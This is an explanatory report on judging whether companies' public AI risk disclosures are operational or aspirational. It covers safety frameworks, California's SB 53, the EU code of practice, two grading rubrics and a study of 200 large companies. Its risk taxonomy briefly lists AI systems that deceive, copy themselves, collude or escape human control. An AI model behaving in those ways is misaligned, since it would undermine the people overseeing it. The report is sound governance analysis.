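# How to judge whether a company's AI risk disclosure is operational or aspirational

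## What companies publish about AI risk and what makes it operational

An AI risk disclosure is any public statement by a company about the AI risks it faces or creates and what it does about them. For example, a bank may warn shareholders that its lending model might discriminate, or a developer of large AI models may publish the test score at which it would hold back a release. Investors, regulators, business customers and campaigners read these statements to learn how the company will behave, because they cannot observe its internal workings.

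An operational disclosure lets an outsider predict what the company will do, judge whether that would be adequate, and later check whether the company did it. An aspirational disclosure states values, concern or intent without describing a process that an outsider could predict or check. Most long documents contain both, so the labels fit passages better than they fit whole companies.

### The documents

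The most common source is the annual report. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) collected 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies, including an annual report from every company. The relevant passages are mostly risk factors, which warn investors of something that could harm the company. *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, a review by Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, explains that materiality limits what goes into these reports. Information is material if leaving it out could sway the decisions of the report's main readers, who for a financial report are investors and lenders. Harm to the public therefore belongs in a financial report mainly to the extent that it would cost the company money. Sustainability reports have different readers, and a company is supposed to use them to cover its effects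 on people and the environment whether or not those effects change its finances.

The same review compared formal reports from 50 companies, half of them technology companies, and found that the risks they covered varied by type of report. In their financial reports, 82% of the companies discussed the risk of breaking laws on technology or liability, but none did so in a report specifically about AI. By contrast, 44% covered bias and fairness in AI-specific reports and 36% in financial reports. These figures count any mention of a topic, and the reviewers gave borderline cases the benefit of the doubt. They concluded that the quantity of disclosure exceeds its quality.

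Companies use AI principles and policy pages to state their values, typically ones such as fairness, transparency and human oversight. In the Partnership on AI sample, 88% of the technology companies and 40% of the others had published a commitment of this sort in a formal report or policy. The reviewers left out ordinary web pages and publicity material, so the true shares are probably higher. Aspirational language is easiest to find on these pages, because a company can state a value without giving a date, a test or the name of anyone responsible.

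A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from its models, on the scale of AI-assisted biological weapons, major cyberattacks, or a system that escapes human control. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. A typical framework covers how the company looks for dangerous capabilities, what level of capability triggers a response, which safeguards it would then apply, when it would pause, and who decides. Most of these documents stem from voluntary promises companies made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that twelve companies had kept the promise to publish a framework and six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not. Alibaba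 and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

Model reports, which developers usually call model cards or system cards, record the tests a company ran on one model, the results, and the safeguards it put in place. Stelling and colleagues scored only safety frameworks and left out model reports, because a framework commits a company to keep doing something, while a model report may describe something done once. Their example is Anthropic, which in 2022 described letting testers attack a model without a fixed script. If the current framework does not mention the practice, an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic still follows it or dropped it after one experiment. Model reports become useful later, when someone wants to check whether a company kept a promise. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released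 its model Grok 4 without a model card. Because of that earlier promise, the missing model card was a broken commitment.

### Who has to publish what

For most companies, the annual report is the only compulsory document. In 2025, US rules required most listed companies to describe the material factors that make an investment in them risky, and the UK Companies Act required all but small companies to describe their principal risks and uncertainties. Neither rule singled out AI, so a company had to discuss it only if it judged AI to be a material or principal risk. Saeri and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no framework standardizes what ordinary companies report about AI risk or where they report it.

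Developers of the most advanced models face more specific duties, above all in California. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as those with annual gross revenue above $500 million. Under section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code, such a developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card or model card can serve as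 that report. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why.

New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It is somewhat uncertain how long the state laws will stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported in late November that federal authorities had taken steps to override state AI laws since December 2025, and that the privacy group EPIC had contested each one. California was still implementing SB 53 that month.

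In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. A provider can show that it complies by signing a voluntary code of practice, whose safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Signatories must supply their safety frameworks to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, so this disclosure is mainly to a regulator. Every provider must also make a narrower disclosure to the public, a summary of the content used to train its models, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).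 The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Requiring a company to publish a disclosure does not by itself make the disclosure operational. SB 53 lists ten topics on which a developer must describe its approach, including the thresholds it uses to spot dangerous capabilities, but the list does not specify where a threshold should lie or how precisely the developer must state it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how detailed a framework should be as one of the choices California still faces. The law also gives developers an incentive to be vague, because they can be fined for failing to comply with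 their own frameworks, and a vague framework is easier to comply with.

### Why outsiders rely on documents

Nobody outside a company can watch it identify and manage the risks of its AI systems. Public documents are one of the few signals available, and Saeri and colleagues call them imperfect because a company may recognize a risk and manage it well but keep quiet, perhaps to protect a competitive advantage, while another may write about the risk at length for appearances and do little. An outsider with only the documents will underrate the first company and overrate the second, and cannot tell which mistake applies without an independent audit.

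Regulators now see somewhat more than the public does. The AI Office can demand information, and large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. But the Californian system still starts with the company's account. Ziosi and co-authors describe its logic as "trust but verify", in which the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and public bodies then test their claims.

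Disclosure can also change conduct, at least where what is disclosed is easy to measure. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, they cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers, according to research cited by Saeri and colleagues. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. Readers can compare a company's emissions in tonnes from year to year, but AI risk has no common unit, so holding a company to its statement depends much more on the wording.

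### Three questions

A disclosure is operational if an outsider can use it to predict what the company will decide, assess whether its planned responses are adequate, and determine whether it has kept its commitments. This definition is based on the work of Stelling and colleagues, who read the twelve safety frameworks and concluded that vague commitments made all three difficult.

Readers have a basis for predicting what a company will do if its disclosure ties a stated event to a stated response. But many developers write that they "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". Both pausing and continuing would be consistent with those words, so readers can't tell which to expect.

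To judge whether a company's planned response to a risk would be enough, a reader needs to know what the response consists of, and several companies promise only to develop safeguards later. The reader also needs something to measure the response against, ideally a stated risk tolerance, which is the most risk the company will accept, given as a probability and a severity of harm. A company that never states its risk tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it settles for, but outsiders will find it very hard to examine.

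*Did the company do it?* To answer this, outsiders need evidence they can find afterwards, such as a dated report, a published test result or an external auditor's findings. "Our safety committee reviews every model before release" is a clear prediction and might be a good policy, but if the committee publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it met.

A disclosure can pass on one of the three questions and fail on another, and none of them is about whether the company's policy is good. Suppose a developer announces that it will release any model scoring below 95% on a test of bioweapons knowledge, and that it will publish every score. Experts might think the limit is recklessly high, but the disclosure is still operational because they can see the number and object to it. If a company with far better instincts writes only of its "deep commitment to safety", experts have no specific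 limit to object to.

There is a reasonable case for vague commitments, because safety frameworks deal partly with dangers that have not appeared yet, and a company that fixes its response too early may choose the wrong one. Stelling and colleagues grant that discretion may be pragmatic given the technical uncertainty, and that detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability. They reply that this exposure is the accountability a framework is meant to provide. Their answer to the case for discretion is weaker, though they allow that outside auditors who verify a company's actual practice could make up for the lack of firm public commitments. So far few companies offer such audits in a form the public can use, so readers have to rely mostly on the framework's wording.

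In this report, "aspirational" always describes a company's text. Stelling and colleagues use the word differently when they call their own scoring standard "an aspirational benchmark", meaning that it draws on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and is higher than anything AI companies currently achieve.

### A ladder from silence to a checkable process

A company's disclosure can fall at several steps between saying nothing and making a promise that others can verify. The ladder below is this report's own summary of those steps, and published rubrics for scoring texts divide them differently. The example sentences are invented, but they could all come from one company that uses AI to screen job applicants.

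| Rung | Invented example | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | "Our success depends on hiring talented people." | Nothing; the reader cannot even tell that the company uses AI |
| Mention of AI | "We use AI responsibly to find the best candidates." | Learn that AI is in use |
| Named risk | "Our screening tool could discriminate against some applicants." | Ask the company what it is doing about discrimination |
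| Described process | "We test the tool for bias and correct any problems we find." | Predict roughly what the company will do |
| Checkable process | "If any group's pass rate falls below 80% of the highest, our head of hiring suspends the tool within a week; we publish the rates every March." | Predict the response, argue about the 80%, and look for the figures in March |

Only the "checkable process" level is fully operational. The example for "mention of AI" contains the word "responsibly", but neither that word nor another page of similar language would move it to a higher level. "Described process" is the level most likely to mislead a reader because it sounds like a procedure, yet the company could run one crude test a year, find no problem, and have done everything it wrote.

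Saeri and colleagues searched for 24 kinds of AI risk and found that 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged none of them. Among the largest 1,000, they estimate the share at 62%, plus or minus eight percentage points. They counted a risk as acknowledged if the company recognized that it exists or is relevant, even if the company described no response, so their count cannot show how many companies have operational disclosures.

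The ladder works best on one risk at a time, because a company can be on different rungs for different risks and a single grade would hide the difference. In the same study, 85% of general-purpose AI developers acknowledged the risk of discrimination, while 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

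## How scoring rubrics turn a text into a grade

A reader using a rubric scores a safety framework on one criterion at a time and may then combine the scores into a single grade. Two research groups have published rubrics for these frameworks in enough detail for others to reuse them. The Centre for the Governance of AI's rubric has seven broad questions for experts, while the one from SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, has 65 narrower criteria that graders score from the text alone.

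### Seven questions for experts

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung wrote *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* for the Centre for the Governance of AI in September 2024, when only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic had published a framework. The rubric groups seven criteria into three categories. Effectiveness is about whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, adherence is about whether the company will follow it, and assurance is about whether outsiders can confirm either of these. Each criterion has two to four indicators, 21 in all, which are narrower points for the grader to consider.

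| Category | Criterion | What the grader asks | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | If the company followed the framework, would risks probably stay acceptable? | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Does the framework allow for uncertainty? | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard will it be to meet the commitments? | Difficulty, competence, resources |
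| Adherence | Compliance | Will the company probably do what it committed to do? | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Do the staff who carry out the framework have the power to do so? | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework? | Expert review, implementation audits |

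To grade credibility, for example, an expert first looks for a causal pathway, meaning a chain of reasoning that leads from the company's tests and safeguards to an acceptable level of risk. The expert then looks for evidence that the chain holds, such as controlled experiments, and for agreement among other experts. Alaga and colleagues trust agreement less than experiments because experts may be biased. They also separate credibility from best practice, so a company could follow every current industry recommendation and still get a poor grade if those recommendations would not keep risks acceptable.

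Grades run from A to F, including E. Each grade combines three judgments: how fully the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement, and whether the effort behind it matches the stakes. A framework with a C satisfies the core of the criterion, has notable room for improvement, and shows slightly too little effort. A framework with a D satisfies the criterion only in part, needs major improvement, and shows clearly too little effort. If the three judgments support different grades, as when a company works very hard on a poor framework, the definitions leave the choice to the grader.

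Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to collect the grades. The cheapest is a survey, in which independent experts (ideally more than 20) grade each criterion and explain their reasons, and the organizers publish the average and the spread. In a Delphi study, the experts complete the same survey, read an anonymized summary of everyone's reasoning, meet in a workshop and can then change their grades. This takes longer, and participants may defer to the most prominent person instead of the best argument. In an audit, the graders also see confidential material and can interview staff or watch safety tests, if the company cooperates.

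The choice of method matters a great deal for this rubric because several criteria are about the company more than its text. A company can state in its framework that the safety team is independent, but a reader has little way to tell whether a product manager can overrule that team. Alaga and colleagues think audits would help most with credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment. An outside reader who has only the published document should therefore treat any grade on those four criteria as tentative.

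"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" lists six limitations of its rubric. A poor grade shows a company what to improve but not how, because the rubric contains no sample commitments. Concepts such as robustness are hard to measure objectively, so graders may be inconsistent. Some criteria can be judged only by people with AI safety expertise, who are scarce. The criteria are probably incomplete, since nobody yet fully understands what makes a framework good. Graders may struggle to tell neighboring grades apart, especially in the middle of the scale. The rubric also doesn't weight the criteria, although a framework with an F for both credibility and robustness would deserve little praise even if it earned an A on everything else.

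This last problem is part of why they advise against a single overall grade. For graders who want one anyway, they sketch a formula that multiplies the three categories together:

(weight 1 × Effectiveness) × (weight 2 × Adherence) × (weight 3 × Assurance)

Multiplying category scores penalizes a weak category much more than averaging them does. That seems right when a company makes excellent promises it is unlikely to keep. But the weights in this formula don't affect how frameworks compare. Doubling the weight on effectiveness doubles every framework's score and leaves the ratios between them unchanged. To make one category count for more, a grader would have to use the weights as exponents.

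### Sixty-five criteria with checklists

Alaga and colleagues illustrated their rubric with invented grades for five hypothetical frameworks. Stelling and colleagues of SaferAI graded twelve real frameworks in a study first posted in December 2025 and later revised. They took their criteria from a 2025 paper by Campos and others that adapts risk management from industries such as nuclear power and aviation to AI. They sorted these criteria into four dimensions.

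Risk identification (9 criteria) covers how a company finds out what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation (15) covers its risk tolerance and the risk indicators, control indicators and thresholds that put the tolerance into practice. Risk treatment (21) covers the safeguards and how the company monitors whether they work. Risk governance (20) covers who decides, who can challenge the decision, and who checks.

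Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total, and each criterion within it is weighted by how important the researchers consider it. Covering the main risks known from the research literature counts for 5% of a company's total, while promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators counts for about 0.2%. The weights are public, so a reader who thinks such a promise matters more can recalculate the total.

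Graders choose from seven scores:

| Score | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the criterion |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement |
| 25% | A partial treatment with few details |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | A comprehensive and mature treatment |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The steps on the scoring scale are closer together at the two ends because Stelling and colleagues wanted to separate a company that ignores a topic from one that barely mentions it. Firm commitments score higher than discretionary language such as "we may consider".

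One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything for consistency, and the team revised the scores until little disagreement remained. This procedure probably removes careless mistakes, but it can't measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent readers give the same text the same score, because the reviewers were checking existing scores. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators might differ, particularly over the line between 25% and 50%. Their remedy was to publish the score, their reasoning, and any passages they relied on for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion. The explanations run to more than 100,000 words.

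### One criterion from checklist to total

Criterion 2.1.1.1 is about whether a company defines its risk tolerance at least in words. The checklist requires the framework to state clearly and explicitly the maximum risk the company will accept in each risk domain. The company can express this limit as a number, such as deaths from biological weapons or economic damage from cyberattacks, or it can describe a scenario.

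The graders gave Amazon's framework 25% because it implies a risk tolerance without stating one. The nearest passage defines "Critical Capability Thresholds" as capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks". For biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, the threshold is a model that would let someone without expertise reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. The graders recommended that Amazon state its tolerance explicitly and keep it separate from the capabilities it tests for. On the same criterion, Google DeepMind got 10% and Meta, which lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, got 75%.

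The 25% then passes through four rounds of averaging:

| Level | How the score arises | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance defined in words | Read from the text | 25% |
| Risk tolerance defined | Average of 25% and two scores of 0% for stating it in numbers | 8% |
| Setting a risk tolerance | The 8% counts for four fifths; the process for choosing the tolerance (0%) counts for one fifth | 7% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | The 7% counts for 35%; turning the tolerance into thresholds (22%) counts for 65% | 16% |
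| Overall | Average of the four dimensions: 11%, 16%, 23% and 21% | 18% |

The last step for every company is to average its scores. Anthropic's 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% average to 34%. The published figures are rounded, so an average recalculated from them can be off by a point.

The risk tolerance criterion carries about 2.3% of the total weight. If Amazon rewrote the passage well enough to earn 100%, its overall score would rise by less than two points. A company can therefore fix one of the most important sentences in its framework and barely change its grade. The score on that criterion is more useful than the overall grade to someone who wants to know about risk tolerance.

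Averaging also lets a high score on one dimension offset a low score on another. xAI and NVIDIA both scored 16% overall, although xAI scored only 5% on risk treatment and NVIDIA scored at least 11% on every dimension. If Stelling and colleagues had multiplied the four dimension scores, as Alaga and colleagues suggest for their categories, NVIDIA's result would have been about a third higher than xAI's.

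Publishing everything also exposes errors. One group of three criteria, on risk indicators, has stated weights of 45%, 45% and 10%. The South Korean company Naver scored 10%, 0% and 0% on them, which should give 4.5%, but the published figure is 15%. Other companies' figures for this group are also off, and most are too high. The group makes up only about 5% of the total, so the discrepancies change no company's overall score by much more than half a point.

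### When an outside check can replace detail

For two topics, security measures and safeguards against misuse, the rubric scores a company in two ways and uses only the higher score. The first score is a weighted average of how precisely the company describes its safeguards (60%) and the evidence it gives that they are sufficient (40%). The second is for committing to have independent experts verify the safeguards.

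For example, G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, earned 50% for describing its safeguards against misuse and 0% for evidence, for a combined score of 30%. Its commitment to outside verification was discretionary and earned only 25%, so G42 kept the higher score of 30%. A firm and detailed commitment worth 75% would have raised the score for the whole topic to 75%.

The rule reflects Stelling and colleagues' view that outside audits can make up for weak public promises. Its drawback is that readers could know that someone competent had checked a company's safeguards without knowing what the safeguards were, so they could not predict what the company would do. The rule did not change any results, because no company scored higher for outside verification than it did by the ordinary route.

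### What the twelve companies scored

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median was 18%, and no company exceeded 50% in any dimension. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. This may have helped G42 anticipate what graders would look for, so its third place should be treated with some caution.

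To find out how much companies could improve by adopting practices that already exist, Stelling and colleagues calculated a peer ceiling. This is the score a company would get if it matched the best score any real company earned on each criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |
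| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Overall | 18% | 54% | 36 |

The first version of the study reported a top score of 35% and a ceiling of 52%, so both pairs of numbers are in use.

A ceiling three times the median suggests that most companies could write a much better framework by copying one another. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow risk committees and internal audits from banking and other industries that have long used them. Stelling and colleagues suspect that the main problem in governance is that companies haven't adopted practices that already exist. In risk analysis, even the ceiling is low, and they think the methods for measuring and limiting these risks may not exist yet.

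The ceiling is probably somewhat too high, though, because taking the best of twelve scores on every criterion also collects the graders' most generous readings. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). They point out that a company with less capable models may find an ambitious promise easier to publish because it faces less pressure to act on it.

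These scores describe the frameworks available in October 2025, which for Anthropic was version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Version 3.0 (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, and SaferAI does not appear to have rescored it or any other newer framework. The new version drops Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally. Losing all its marks for pausing would lower the company's overall score by about 1.6 points, but version 3.0 also has sections on risk reports and their external review, which could earn it marks on other criteria.

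The change also shows how the two rubrics differ on feasibility. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that on balance it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. The rubric by Alaga and colleagues grades feasibility, so replacing an unrealistic promise with a realistic one could raise that grade. SaferAI's rubric has no such criterion, so a company that withdraws a promise it could not have kept only loses marks.

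The nearest thing to a later rescoring is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. One of the six domains, safety frameworks, has four indicators with the same names as SaferAI's dimensions. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. These grades can't show whether the frameworks have improved since October 2025, because each expert chose how to weight the indicators and the institute published only the averages. The panel also gave a D- to Z.ai and Alibaba, neither of which had published a framework, so its grades reflect more than the text of frameworks.

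### Does a high score mean a good process?

SaferAI's criteria assess whether a framework describes a process, so a framework can score well even if the process is bad. For example, a developer could get credit for having a capability threshold but set it so high that a dangerous model would stay below it. It could also promise an external audit, then hire auditors with too little expertise or independence to find anything. Stelling and colleagues give both examples and concede that their method can't detect either problem. They say that judging quality would require internal documents and data on how well the safeguards perform, which outsiders don't have.

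Low scores are more informative than high ones. A framework without a threshold gives readers good reason to think the process it describes is inadequate. If the framework does have a threshold, somebody still has to judge whether it is in the right place. Some checklists partly address this by requiring a justification, for instance for how often a company tests its models, but a company can meet that requirement with a poor justification.

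Under Alaga and colleagues' rubric, graders judge quality directly as part of credibility. This requires scarce experts, whose judgments are harder for others to check than a score with a quotation next to it. A sensible way to combine the two rubrics would be to use SaferAI's checklists to identify a company's commitments, then ask experts about the most important ones.

At least one criterion in SaferAI's rubric rewards aspirational language. The criterion on "tone from the top" gives credit for wording that clearly expresses a strong commitment to managing risk. xAI earned 50% on it, partly for the statement that it "seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models". No outsider could predict or check anything from that sentence. The criterion makes up less than 1% of the total score, so it has little effect on the grade.

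### Is nuclear power the right comparison?

A critic could also object that SaferAI holds a young industry to the standards of much older ones. Airlines and nuclear operators developed their methods over decades, so a score of 34% may reflect the choice of benchmark more than the company's practices. An earlier exercise with a different benchmark supports this objection. Ahead of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence compared companies' safety policies with practices recommended by the British government, and gave Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58%. SaferAI gave the same companies 34% and 18%. The documents and dates also differ, so the benchmark can't explain the whole drop, but readers need to know what 100% stands for to interpret either pair of scores.

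Stelling and colleagues chose the demanding benchmark to show the gap between current practice and what investors, regulators and the public may expect of a high-risk industry. They argue that AI developers may need more foresight than older industries did. Aviation and nuclear power became safer largely by learning from accidents, but some AI accidents could be irreversible or spread worldwide. They also note that their criteria resemble parts of the EU's code of practice, which leading developers have signed.

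On nine of the 65 criteria, no company scored above 10%. Some of these criteria call for methods that may not exist yet, such as expressing the whole risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity, so it is hard to blame a company for lacking them. But all twelve companies also scored 0% on the criterion for promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, which a company could promise without any new research.

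How harshly to judge the low scores depends partly on what a framework is for. Stelling and colleagues think flexible wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn, but under California's law and the EU's code, frameworks are a way to hold companies to account. The peer ceiling of 54% is a gentler standard than 100% because it includes only what some AI company has already put in writing. Anthropic gets a little under two thirds of the way to that ceiling, and the median company gets one third of the way.

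## Does the disclosure name risks that are specific to AI?

Readers can't judge how a company handles a risk until they know which risk it means. To name an AI risk, a disclosure must identify AI as a cause, a kind of harm, and someone who would suffer it. "Technology may affect our business" identifies the business as a possible victim, but not AI or the harm. L'Oréal's code of ethics includes all three when it discusses an AI tool that identifies skin concerns and recommends products, but works less well on some skin tones. Consumers with those skin tones would get worse advice.

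Many passages are close to the line between AI-specific and general risks. Apple's 2025 annual report warns that the risk of accidentally disclosing personal data can grow with "new and complex technologies, such as artificial intelligence features". AI is only an example here, and the sentence would mean nearly the same without it. The investment company Blackstone explains how AI adds to the same risk. Someone might type confidential information into an AI application, and it could end up in a dataset that competitors can access. Saeri and colleagues counted both passages as naming an AI risk, but only Blackstone's gives a reader much to ask about. They did not count general mentions of "privacy concerns" with no link to AI, descriptions of AI products that mention no risk, or the views of outsiders, such as shareholder proposals printed in a company's report.

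### A fixed list of risks

Without a list of AI risks, two readers may look for different ones, and neither will easily notice what a company left out. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorts most of them into 24 kinds in seven domains. Existing classifications covered only 8 of the 24 kinds on average, so a company that used one as its checklist would probably miss most of the 24.

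| Domain | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance (a system works worse for some groups) |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; AI security vulnerabilities |
| Misinformation | False information (spread by accident); loss of consensus reality (people no longer share basic facts) |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and influence; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
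| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralization; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human creativity; competitive dynamics (racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety); governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Misalignment; dangerous capabilities (such as deception or self-copying); lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks (AI systems that collude or set off failures in one another) |

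To apply the list, a reader marks each of the 24 risks as present or absent in a company's documents and keeps the sentence that justifies each mark. Someone else can then repeat the exercise and see where the two readings differ. Slattery and colleagues also classify risks by cause, separating those that come from human decisions from those that come from an AI system's actions, and intended outcomes from unintended ones. The second classification helps when a passage mentions AI but leaves its role unclear.

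The categories overlap somewhat. Saeri and colleagues give the L'Oréal passage as an example of both discrimination and unequal performance. Slattery and colleagues haven't formally tested whether people outside their team would sort new risks the same way. Small differences between two companies' counts therefore mean little.

### How the 200 companies were read

Saeri and colleagues applied this list to the world's 100 largest companies by stock market value in December 2025, plus 100 drawn at random from ranks 101 to 1,000. They searched company websites in January and February 2026, retrieved annual reports by hand, and used AI agents to look for documents published elsewhere. A language model screened the 13,999 search results, and a person made the final decision on each one. In June the researchers emailed the companies to ask for corrections. The emails reached 173 companies, and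 16 replied.

The 539 documents included 223 annual reports, 66 environmental and social reports, and 64 overviews or statements of AI principles. The researchers searched them for 165 terms, including "machine learning", "deepfake" and "prompt injection", and extracted up to 2,000 characters around each match, which produced 7,085 passages. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then classified whether each passage acknowledged an AI risk and which of the 24 kinds it was, and quoted the evidence. A person reviewed the evidence for every company and every risk before recording an acknowledgement.

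The researchers checked the model on 500 passages that people had coded independently. They used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement on whether a passage acknowledged any risk. Kappa is 0 if two coders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a person, and 0.43 to 0.72 between two people. The researchers also measured how much two sets of labels overlapped on which risks a passage named, where 1 is a perfect match. The average overlap was 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and a person, and 0.48 to 0.64 between two people.

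The human coders often disagreed about what counts as an acknowledgement. That problem is more basic than any errors the language model made, so the model was probably not the weakest part of the method. The final human review may have reduced the disagreement without removing it.

To estimate results for the largest 1,000 companies, Saeri and colleagues gave each of the top 100 a weight of 1 and each of the randomly drawn companies a weight of 9, so that 100 companies could stand for 900. With 32% of the top 100 acknowledging no AI risk, the estimate of 62% for the top 1,000 implies that 65 of the 100 smaller companies acknowledged none either:

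(32 × 1 + 65 × 9) / 1,000 ≈ 62%

The weighting makes the estimates for rare risks fragile. Only one company in the sample, the information publisher Wolters Kluwer, acknowledged competitive dynamics as a risk. Because it came from the random draw, it counts as 0.9% of the largest 1,000 companies in the results.

### What companies acknowledge

Companies in the top 100 acknowledged an average of 2.9 of the 24 risks, compared with an estimated 1.1 for the top 1,000. Five risks made up over half of all acknowledgements. The last column below gives experts' estimates of how likely each risk is to cause severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments take no further measures against it.

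| Risk | Top 100 companies | Top 1,000 (estimate) | Experts' likelihood of severe harm or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 19% | 39% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16% | 50% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11% | 36% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 12% | 44% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 11% | 37% |
| Lack of transparency | 19% | 7% | 32% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 18% | 4% | 36% |
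| False information | 16% | 9% | 52% |
| Environmental harm | 16% | 6% | 40% |
| AI security vulnerabilities | 15% | 2% | 44% |
| Disinformation and influence | 12% | 4% | 48% |
| Toxic content | 9% | 2% | 29% |
| Governance failure | 7% | 3% | 48% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 2% | 35% |
| Unequal performance | 4% | 1% | 35% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | under 1% | 36% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | under 1% | 54% |
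| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 3% | 47% |
| Misalignment | 2% | under 1% | 39% |
| Multi-agent risks | 1% | under 1% | 34% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 1% | 53% |
| Power centralization | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| AI welfare | 0% | 0% | not reported |

The same label can cover a company that fears a risk and one that might create it. PepsiCo and T-Mobile count under "weapons and cyberattacks" because they warn that criminals may use AI to break into their systems. Microsoft counts because it considers whether its own models could help someone attack critical infrastructure. The definition of "devaluation of human creativity" is mostly about harm to people who make a living from creative work, and the Japanese trading company Itochu writes about performers whose voices others have cloned. But Disney and Qualcomm also count under that label because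 they warn that copyright law may not protect what they make with AI. So at least some of the most common acknowledgements are about threats to the company itself.

Companies in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications, acknowledged the most risks, with an average of 7.1 in the top 100. Finance and insurance averaged 2.9. The large group that covers most manufacturing, mining and construction averaged 0.6. When companies were grouped by what they do with AI, developers of general-purpose models had the highest average, at 8.1.

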